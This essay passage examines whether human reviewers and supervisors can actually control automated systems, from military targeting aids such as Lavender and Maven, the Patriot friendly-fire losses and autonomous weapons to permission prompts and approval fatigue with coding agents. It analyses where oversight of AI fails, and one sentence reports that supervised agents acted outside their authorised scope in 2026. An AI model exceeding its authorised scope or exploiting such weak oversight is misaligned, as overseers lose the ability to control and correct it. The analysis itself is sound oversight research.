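In a hypothetical example, a program recommends 1,000 strikes, of which 100 would be unlawful. A reviewer spends 20 seconds on each. She catches 40 per cent of the unlawful ones and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the rest, so 60 unlawful strikes go ahead and 45 lawful ones are blocked. Of the 915 strikes she approves, 6.6 per cent are unlawful, compared with 10 per cent without her review.

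Her approval rate of 91.5 per cent is a poor measure of how well she does her job. A perfect reviewer would approve 90 per cent. A colleague who rejected 85 recommendations at random would also approve 91.5 per cent, but stop only eight or nine of the unlawful strikes.

The table varies the time she takes, the machine's error rate and the number of recommendations. The catch rates are assumptions as well.

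| Situation | Unlawful | Share caught | Unlawful, approved | Lawful, blocked | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 recommendations, 20 seconds each | 100 | 40% | 60 | 45 | 5.6 |
| Five minutes each | 100 | 80% | 20 | 45 | 83 |
| Better machine, 20 seconds each | 20 | 40% | 12 | 49 | 5.6 |
| Better machine, less alert reviewer | 20 | 20% | 16 | 49 | 5.6 |
| The same with 10,000 recommendations | 200 | 20% | 160 | 490 | 56 |

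Spending five minutes on each case would save 40 more people or groups from an unlawful strike, but it would take 15 times as many hours. An army that bought the program for its speed would have to work much more slowly or hire many more reviewers. The extra time also helps only if the reviewer has evidence to examine.

The better machine is wrong in 2 per cent of cases instead of 10. Its reviewer may well become less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Even with a less alert reviewer, 16 unlawful strikes go ahead instead of 60.

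However, she now contributes less. She stops four unlawful strikes and blocks 49 lawful ones, whereas with the worse machine she stopped 40 and blocked 45. More than nine in ten of her rejections are now mistaken, so commanders who review them may reasonably ask whether she is needed. A lower error rate can also lead to more unlawful acts if the number of decisions grows faster than the error rate falls. If commanders use the better machine to strike ten times as often, for example, 160 unlawful strikes go ahead, far more than with the worse machine.

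### Lavender

The best-known real case resembles the first row of the table. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that a sample check had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

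The army denied the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own directives.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, also think the first account was probably wrong to claim that officers had only seconds to decide. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement.

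Where control failed, if it did, depends on which account is right. If officers had only 20 seconds, the approval step checked almost nothing. If commanders chose a low threshold and officers applied it with care, the reviewers may have done what their superiors asked, and people in the outer loop had already made the decisive choice. Outsiders can't confirm either version without records of how long officers looked, what they saw and how often they refused. A strike based on a wrong identification isn't automatically unlawful, because the legal test is whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. Spending 20 seconds checking a person's sex would hardly meet that standard if officers had more time and information.

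### Targeting in Iran

Less is known about the American use of AI in the 2026 war against Iran. US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, write that senior commanders received information through Maven in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took, and that such software was key to how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. In their account, commanders still made the decisions, so Maven was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon.

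Even before the war, an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fewer people and more targets leave less human attention for each target, unless the work the software removes is mostly clerical. It may be, and officers could then spend the time they once spent collecting files on judging them. But the published figures concern speed and staffing. To tell whether commanders catch the software's errors, one would also need to know how often they rejected a recommendation and how often they were right.

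Kahn and colleagues caution that an officer who accepts bad advice may not be biased, and this applies to both wars. If an organisation's standing procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault.

### Permission prompts

Software agents put ordinary users in the strike officer's position many times a day. A coding agent may wait for the user's approval before it runs a command, changes a file or connects to a website. The user usually makes each of these decisions while trying to get other work done.

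Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so a careful user would also approve most of it.

Other figures from the company suggest that many users tire of being asked for approval. New users let the agent act without individual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Some of the experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe to hand over. In sessions without individual approval, users supervise the agent but don't decide on each action.

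In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. They say the job is hard partly because the user has to pursue her own goal and supervise at the same time. To judge a single request properly, she would have to remember the agent's plan and earlier actions, and foresee what the next command will do. The agent also produces text and actions faster than she can read them. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

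The evidence for approval fatigue is weaker than the evidence for automation bias in general. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that draws largely on self-reports, observations of developers and older research on automation. A direct test would mix harmful requests with harmless ones and check whether users catch fewer of the harmful ones in the third hour than in the first. Approval fatigue is still plausible, and long use may also weaken the skills that a reviewer needs. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that, because developers often train models on human feedback, approvals that users gave without thinking could teach later agents that bad actions were acceptable.

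### Does a weak reviewer do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green disputes the idea that an imperfect reviewer, such as one who catches 40 per cent of unlawful strikes, is better than none. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some demand "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them rely on people to judge algorithmic advice and correct its errors, which experiments show they do poorly.

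He goes further, arguing that such policies legitimise flawed systems. A promise of human review reassures legislators and the public, so an agency can adopt a tool that they would otherwise reject. When the tool does harm, blame falls on the official who approved the decision, although the agency chose the tool and the vendor built it.

Whether this is right depends on what would happen without the reviewer. If the army in the invented example would use its program anyway, removing her would allow 40 more unlawful strikes. If the army could adopt the program only because it promised a reviewer, then the 60 unlawful strikes she misses have to be compared with the number officers would have ordered without the program, which could be higher or lower.

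Green examined the wording of policies and the research on human judgement, but this evidence can't establish how often agencies adopt a tool because oversight was promised. The experiments support his first claim better than his second, and even the first is too sweeping to fit the child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania or the cadets at West Point. His argument about the burden of proof is stronger. An agency that justifies a risky system by pointing to the person who approves its decisions is making a factual claim about that person, and the agency can test that claim with planted errors before anyone relies on it.

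## What happens when people only watch and can step in?

Unlike the reviewers in these experiments, who had to answer before anything happened, a person on the loop doesn't have to answer at all. The system acts unless she objects, so her silence counts as consent. If the operator of the air-defence battery says nothing before a shot, she may have checked the track and agreed with the software, but she may also have been looking at a different track, lost her data link, or still been deciding. The guns fire in all of these cases, and a log entry that reads "no objection" doesn't show which one occurred.

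If the guns needed approval to fire, the same lapses would keep them from firing. Supervising also differs from answering requests for approval, because a supervisor has to notice without any prompt that something needs her attention. She then has to work out what is going wrong, decide whether to step in, and do it before the machine's action takes effect. If noticing takes her ten seconds, understanding another fifteen and pressing the button five, she can't prevent anything that happens within half a minute, though she may prevent the next action of the same kind. Long stretches without problems, which buyers of automation pay for, make her slower to notice and understand a problem when one occurs.

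### Why good automation makes poor supervisors

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this problem can get worse as machines improve. She wrote mainly about process plants, where computers ran normal production and operators took over when something went wrong. She argued that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but leave operators whatever tasks the designers can't work out how to automate.

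Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner by the time she is needed. She also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

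Even a perfectly skilled operator may not know what the system is doing when she has to step in. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in quickly must act without that preparation.

Citing vigilance studies from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can watch a source effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash had this kind of job. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer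 can, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

One of Bainbridge's objections applies even to an alert supervisor. If a computer makes decisions because it is faster than a person and weighs more information, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the designers used a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the supervisor's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is fair for errors that look just like correct decisions, but a little too strong in general, since a person can sometimes see that a result is absurd without being able to recompute it, as Petrov did with the five missiles.

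Her remedies add expense or slow the plant down. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If operators have to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if that is technically inefficient. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need help, may need the greatest investment in training, an expense that employers who automate to save on staff are unlikely to welcome.

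### Losing the picture

Bainbridge relied largely on reasoning and other people's studies. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of her argument in an experiment prompted by the trouble flight crews have when automation fails. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and compared people who had different amounts of control over it. Then the expert system failed, and people had to do the task without it.

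Endsley and Kiris measured situation awareness, or how well a person perceives and understands what is going on. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, since people who watch a decision being made don't work through the information as they would if they had to make it themselves.

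An experiment is too short for skills to decline, so skill loss can't explain this result. Apparently, people can lose track of what is happening simply because they have stopped taking part. Employers may therefore not avoid the problem by hiring well-trained supervisors.

In a follow-up experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people worked on a changing control task at various levels of automation. In normal operation, they benefited most when the machine carried out the actions. But when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. An army or company that tests a system only in normal operation could therefore choose the arrangement that leaves its people least ready for a failure.

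The review *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the general pattern an "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more reliable and robust, its operators know less about the situation and are less likely to be able to take over. A better machine can still cause less harm even if the person checking it is less alert, as in the example of the 1,000 strikes. But the claim that a person can always step in becomes harder to support, and organisations tend to make it most confidently about systems with a good record.

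### A minute to decide

Scharre used the Patriot's 2003 record to show that crews can limit damage by halting a faulty system. The official inquiries into the losses explain why the crews didn't prevent them.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March 2003. According to a summary the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew saw an incoming missile on their screen and queried the track electronically, but got no reply, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment had lost power. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board.

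The battery was working apart from its battalion, and its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have shown them a friendly aircraft was returning. Their training had covered generic threats but not false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course.

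A few days later, in early April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. American investigators found that this time the aircraft had been mistaken for a ballistic missile.

The Patriot crew launched the missile at the Tornado themselves, so they were formally in the loop. But a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. In practice the crew needed a reason not to fire, and their screen showed none, so their role was close to supervision. A minute is enough time to check what the screen shows, but only if the crew has a second source of information.

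The task force accepted that a largely automatic protocol makes sense under heavy missile attack. But in the Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible.

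### From approving to interrupting

Unlike air-defence crews, users of coding agents often choose their own procedures, and the companies that run the agents can measure what they choose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that as users of Claude Code gain experience, the share of sessions in which they let the agent run without approving each action roughly doubles. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

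Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than a loss of interest. New users approve each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

The interruptions show that people are watching, but the common reasons for interrupting aren't mainly about danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to give the agent missing technical context or to correct it. Some of these corrections may have prevented harm. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Users therefore do notice when an agent isn't getting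 the job done, but a rising interruption rate doesn't show whether they would notice it getting the job done by unacceptable means.

Some turns are also long. The median lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before declining somewhat. That peak is longer than the half-hour for which Bainbridge thought operators could stay attentive. People supervising a coding agent have almost the opposite problem from her control-room operators, who watched dials that barely moved, because the agent produces more text than anyone can read.

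People take part less in harder tasks. In data from Anthropic's interface for outside developers, some form of human involvement accompanied 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on highly complex tasks, such as hunting for unknown security flaws. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. These percentages are rough because Claude itself classified the data and the company can't see reviews that its customers carry out elsewhere. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, which is reassuring for most users but is weak evidence about the few who let agents handle money or medical records.

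On complex tasks, Claude Code also stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it. A supervisor who relies on these questions lets the agent determine when she steps in, which fails when the agent makes a mistake with high confidence. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

In August 2026 Anthropic went further by making auto mode the default for most subscribers' new sessions, according to Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In this mode software, instead of the user, screens the agent's actions. Anthropic supported the change with a test on 1,053 paid developers, in which experimenters replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands.

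A company ran this test on its own product, but Willison, a software developer, agrees that the new mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. The result counts against approval, but it doesn't show that supervision works, because the protection comes from the software. The test didn't measure whether a user who was only watching would have stopped any of the remaining 11 per cent.

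Developers who write reusable instructions for agents make a similar choice in advance. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examined 50 published "loop specifications", which tell an agent what to work towards, how to check its own result and when to stop. Of these, 36 per cent include human approval, mostly before actions that are destructive, affect live systems, involve money or reach the outside world. Only one relies mainly on a human to verify the work, but a person still has to start 78 per cent of them.

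Macedo coded a single public catalogue himself, so these figures don't describe agents in general. The pattern is still sensible because it saves the user's attention for steps she can't undo and avoids some approval fatigue, but it requires the author to know beforehand which steps are dangerous. During 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents under this kind of supervision had acted outside their authorised scope.

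### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and reach a harsher conclusion, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an overseer needs to know the work, think critically and keep track of what the agent is doing. People who hand their work to an agent get less practice at all three, so their abilities decline and they catch fewer mistakes, while the agents take on harder tasks. Agents trained on tired users' approvals may also learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

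The studies cited in their paper support parts of the chain, though the paper reports no experiment of its own. Some document a loss of skill or weaker critical thinking in people who use AI heavily. In others, users took a fluent style or citations as a sign that an answer was right. Developers who oversee coding agents have described becoming distant from the code they are supposed to review, and then struggling to find even simple faults. There is also early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model.

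The slogan is an inference from these findings. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work, and someone who lets a chatbot draft an essay isn't supervising anything. This hardly matters for users of coding agents, because they use the agent and oversee it at the same time. It matters more for an officer whose only job is to watch an air-defence battery. Lower connectivity during a task also doesn't prove lasting damage. Testing the same overseers with planted errors in their first week and again after six months would give more direct evidence, but the paper reports no such test. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback through training "potential".

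They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, often as part of a plan already under way. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison, though it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. They also argue that better explanations from the agent may not solve the problem, because the user needs critical judgement to assess them and may be losing it.

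People who only watch a machine lose different things at different speeds. Their attention can fade within an hour, and they lose track of the situation as soon as they stop taking part. Skill takes much longer to fade, and a newcomer who has always worked with an agent may never acquire it. Bainbridge anticipated this when she worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have.

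Inattention and lack of skill need different remedies. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. A break can restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it won't teach her to read code she has never had to write. Regular work without AI might, though it uses up some of the time the agent saved. It is nearly the same proposal as running the plant by hand in each shift.

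### One supervisor and twenty systems

Even a supervisor who never tires can review only a limited number of decisions. Suppose she oversees twenty systems, which might be drones, trading programs or software agents. Each produces one decision a minute, announces it, and carries it out a minute later unless she objects. A proper review takes 30 seconds, so she can review two of the twenty decisions that arrive each minute, and the other 90 per cent go ahead unreviewed. To check them all, she would have to spend only three seconds on each, or her employer would have to hire nine more supervisors.

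Now suppose that one decision in a hundred is wrong, so the twenty systems make 12 errors in their 1,200 decisions an hour. Suppose also that a supervisor recognises 80 per cent of the errors she reviews for 30 seconds and 10 per cent of those she glances at for three. In the table's third row, software picks out the 120 decisions that look most suspicious, and these include nine of the 12 errors.

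| Arrangement | Decisions reviewed per hour | Errors stopped | Errors that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, random sample, 30 seconds each | 120 | 1 | 11 |
| One supervisor, every decision, 3 seconds each | 1,200 | 1 | 11 |
| One supervisor, sample chosen by software, 30 seconds each | 120 | 7 | 5 |
| Ten supervisors, every decision, 30 seconds each | 1,200 | 10 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but supervision is attractive because a few people can oversee a lot of work. With ten supervisors for twenty systems, most of the saving is gone. The obvious compromise is to have software choose the sample, which moves much of the responsibility to whoever designed the selection. Three of the errors never reach the supervisor. If the selection software tends to miss the same errors as the systems it monitors, far more could go unseen, and she couldn't tell from her screen.

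The one-minute delay is also a generous assumption. If the systems act as soon as they decide, none of these arrangements prevents any errors, and the supervisor can only clean up or stop what follows. Software companies already face a similar problem. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, cite research on the "validation burden", which arises because AI produces work faster than people can expand their capacity to review it. One development lead they interviewed, at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, said that AI had written 22 per cent of its production code.

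### When a stop button is worth having

The best argument for supervision is that waiting for approval can also get people killed. If a rocket will hit the base in eight seconds and the operator needs ten to approve a shot, requiring her approval leaves the base undefended. Nine of the 11 Patriot engagements in 2003 were against real missiles, and the other two killed three friendly airmen. Holding fire every time would have led to fewer deaths only if the nine missiles would have killed fewer than three people in total.

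Armies can also let a battery fire by itself at objects that fly like ballistic missiles and require approval for anything that might be an aircraft. This rule wouldn't have saved the F/A-18, because the aircraft had been misclassified. But it limits automatic fire to targets for which approval is too slow, and a commander can tighten it when many friendly aircraft are flying.

A stop function is worth having even when it can't prevent the first error. The number of wrongful acts before the stop is roughly the number of faulty systems, times the rate at which each one acts, times the minutes it takes somebody to notice and halt them. If a faulty update makes all twenty systems wrong every time, and each makes one decision a minute, they will have made 100 wrong decisions by the time the supervisor halts them five minutes later. Without her, they would have made 9,600 over an eight-hour shift,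 so she has prevented almost 99 per cent of the wrong decisions.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the errors are. A hundred wrongly blocked bank cards are a nuisance the bank can fix, but if the first error is a strike on a hospital, stopping the machine comes too late for the people inside. Stopping can also do harm. A coding agent can usually stop at any moment, but an air-defence battery that shuts down during an attack leaves the base exposed, and an aircraft in flight can't simply stop.

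For Bainbridge, whether a person can handle a failure depends on how much time there is to respond. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wanted it to be automatic. A person can shut the process down if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. By that standard, a human stop button suits many software agents and slow-moving vehicles, but it can't be the main safeguard for a gun that fires within seconds. The harm such a gun does before anyone reacts depends on what people allowed it to do, including where and for how long it may fire.

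## Can limits set in advance replace a person at the moment of action?

Before a commander sends out a weapon to hunt tanks, she can decide what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Suppose she then loses contact with it, and an hour later it destroys a tank that no person has seen. On one view, she decided on that attack when she set the limits. On another, she decided only to release the weapon, and nobody decided to destroy that particular tank.

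Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, defends the first view in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He argues that weapons nobody can guide or override after launch can still be under meaningful human control. Following Sean Welsh, he separates the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, control requires people only in the policy loop.

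Wood argues, in part, that requiring people to control every individual attack, as Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have demanded, would rule out too much. Many anti-missile defences would fail the test, as would the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle. Even a simple weapon that scatters several warheads might fail, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions at the moment it opens. Wood calls such a requirement a "ban in disguise". This objection won't trouble Human Rights Watch, which openly wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it is a problem for anyone who accepts missile defences and still insists on a human decision for each shot.

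### Extending a will or handing it over

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that senses radar reflections, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can distinguish tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machines. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or send it at night, when the farmers are at home and the enemy's tanks are still deployed. She can add a camera and require every sensor to indicate a tank before the weapon attacks. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, she would leave the vibration sensor out of that rule, because otherwise the weapon would hardly ever attack. She can also load a list of markings that identify what it must never strike.

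Wood calls a system "will-extending" if its user knows it well enough to foresee what it will do and narrow the possible outcomes. A soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square, and sends a weapon that can do so, has willed each of those attacks. If the weapon hits a bulldozer by mistake, Wood still counts it as under control, because the soldier knowingly accepted that risk. He compares this to throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, without being sure that no civilians are inside.

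The user of a "will-offloading" system hands the decision over to it. Wood's example is decision-support software that proposes targets. He argues that an officer who simply defers to the software has stopped making moral choices, even if every strike needs that officer's approval. This reverses the usual ranking of human positions, since a commander who has lost contact with her weapon may control it better than an officer in the loop controls the strikes he approves.

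The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a careful commander against a careless reviewer. A tired commander can accept a weapon's default settings without thinking, just as a tired officer can click "approve". Wood himself says that some decision-support systems may improve their users' judgement, depending on design and training. His distinction therefore describes how people use a system more than what kind of system it is. Applying it to a real attack would require finding out what the commander knew and considered before launch.

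Wood also rejects Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. He imagines setting his office thermostat and forgetting that a colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming to a meeting. The thermostat doesn't respond to this reason, but he still controls it, and the failure is his. Similarly, someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, but in a criminally negligent way.

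That is a plausible account of who is responsible, but it makes control easier to achieve and less useful as a safeguard, since a commander who knowingly sends the tank hunter over a building site also counts as controlling it. Wood accepts that people control their tools and not the outcomes. The fact that the commander chose the limits doesn't show that they are good enough to keep the weapon lawful.

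### Who sets the limits

A commander seldom sets the limits alone. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complains that nobody knows what "meaningful human control" means in practice, and examines how armed forces operate. She concludes that the term is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. She had already objected to the debate's narrow focus in a post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018). *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, draws on her work. It describes control over an attack as something many people can share across the phases of a targeting cycle, including mission planning.

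Roff, who in 2016 wanted a fresh human judgement for each attack, takes a similarly broad view in an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. She treats human control as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

For the tank hunter, engineers would test the weapon and record that it confuses bulldozers with tanks. Intelligence staff would report which vehicles are in the valley, a planner would draw the search area, a lawyer would check the plan and the commander would approve it. Together they know far more than an operator who has only a screen and a few seconds to decide. But somebody has to combine what they know. If the engineers know about the bulldozers, the planner knows about a building site and neither tells the other, everyone may have done their own job properly and the weapon will still attack a bulldozer.

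Boulanin and colleagues warn that spreading control in this way can dilute moral responsibility. They also insist that involvement at earlier stages can't replace control measures at the point of use, where someone has to judge the specific attack. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* identifies that person as the commander, who ultimately decides whether to use an autonomous weapon for a particular operation. The law of war already requires her to have information about the place, the target and the weapon's effects.

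### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its users

According to Boulanin and colleagues, a user must be reasonably certain what the weapon will do in the place where she uses it, and must exercise her own judgement and intent in the attack. They sort the ways to do this into three kinds.

- Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, area, operating time and destructive effects. They include fail-safes that make it shut down, destroy itself or return if it malfunctions or leaves its area.
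- Controls on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart. A navy can declare an exclusion zone for civilian ships, for example, and an army can put up barriers and warning signs.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let trained people supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off.

Participants in a 2019 SIPRI and ICRC workshop tested such measures on fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, and found no single combination that suited every case. If a weapon attacks people, Boulanin and colleagues think that supervision or direct human control is likely to be necessary in all circumstances, because a fighter can surrender at any moment. If it attacks only objects, they allow that supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances, provided the limits on the weapon and its surroundings give the user sufficient certainty that no protected person or object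 is at risk.

They think advance limits can sometimes replace a person, but only when the targets are objects and attackers can be confident that civilians are absent. This is stricter than Wood's position, which allows the tank hunter to fly despite some remaining risk to bulldozer drivers.

An enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its supervisor, which makes the limits built into the weapon more important. Supervision also takes many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, under which operating robots safely takes one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Twenty drones with one weapon each would need 41 people, which gives armies a reason to prefer limits set in advance.

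### What people knew when they launched older weapons

Armed forces have long used weapons that nobody steers after launch. They differ in how much the users know beforehand.

| Weapon | Known at launch or activation | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| Radar-guided air-to-air missile | Which aircraft to attack and roughly where it will be | Whether the missile's own radar will find the same aircraft |
| Naval close-in defence gun | The kind of object to attack and the waters around the ship | Which object will come, and when |
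| Radar-hunting loitering munition | The type of radar signal, the search area and the longest flight time | Which radar it will find, exactly where, and who is nearby |
| Anti-personnel mine | Where the mine lies | Who will set it off, and in which year |

The AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, entered service in 1991. As *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?* describes it, the pilot finds a radar track, determines that it is hostile, and releases the missile. The missile flies to a preset volume of air, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates how to intercept it. Nobody controls that last stage, but the pilot has chosen one particular aircraft. The main uncertainty is whether another aircraft could be in that volume of air when the missile arrives, and the pilot can check for traffic before firing.

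Sailors who operate a ship's close-in gun, such as the Phalanx, choose only a class of target. They can still foresee a good deal because the gun defends the space close to the ship and attacks objects that behave like incoming missiles. They can also warn civilian traffic to keep away, and they are on board to switch the gun off.

A radar-hunting munition is closer to the tank hunter. It circles over an area until it detects a matching signal, then dives at the source. A military radar is a lawful target by its nature, so the launch crew can settle much of the question of distinction in advance. Proportionality is harder to settle, because the radar may stand in an empty field or beside a hospital, and the munition homes in on the signal in either case. If planners have surveyed a small area and the flight lasts 20 minutes, they may know almost as much as the pilot did. They know much less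 if the munition circles over a city for six hours.

Mines show how advance limits can fail. The people who lay a mine decide exactly where it is placed, but not when it explodes or who triggers it. Armies tried to make up for this with fences, landmarks and warning signs. Boulanin and colleagues report that these measures ultimately didn't reduce the risks to civilians, and a 1997 treaty prohibited anti-personnel mines.

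Wood argues from precedent that if people had to exercise control at the moment of impact, anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and even long-range artillery would be inherently wrong. The argument is good for missiles and shells aimed at a chosen target, but less convincing for weapons that search for their targets. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people directly supervised the autonomous weapons then in use, except mines, though they say only that *most* loitering munitions were meant to have a supervisor. Armed forces therefore have decades of experience with combining a supervisor and limits set in advance, but much less with relying on those limits alone.

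### One hundred square kilometres for two hours

Tighter limits on a weapon's search area and time reduce the number of civilian objects it can be expected to attack by mistake. Suppose the commander sends the tank hunter to search 100 km² for two hours. Bulldozers and other civilian lookalikes turn up at a rate of 0.01 per km² per hour, and the weapon mistakes 5 per cent of them for tanks. On average, it meets 100 × 2 × 0.01 = 2 lookalikes per mission and attacks 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 of them, an average of one mistaken attack every ten missions. If the commander halves both the area and the time, the expected number falls to 50 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.025, or one every 40 missions.

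The calculation assumes that lookalikes are spread evenly across the area and the two hours, that the weapon examines each one once, and that every misidentification leads to an attack. It also assumes that the error rate from testing holds in the field. But bulldozers cluster around building sites. If the weapon passes the same bulldozer four times, with a separate 5 per cent chance of error each time, the chance of a wrongful attack rises to about 19 per cent. Smoke or mud could also raise the error rate for every machine in the valley on the same day.

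Smaller limits also have a drawback, because the weapon destroys fewer enemy tanks. In the table, enemy tanks appear at a rate of 0.02 per km² per hour, and the weapon destroys every tank it meets until it reaches its limit on attacks.

| Limits | Tanks destroyed | Civilian machines attacked | Civilian machines per tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km², 2 hours | 4 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 50 km², 1 hour | 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
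| 100 km², 2 hours, at most one attack | 0.96 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 100 km², 2 hours at night, with a tenth of the lookalikes | 4 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

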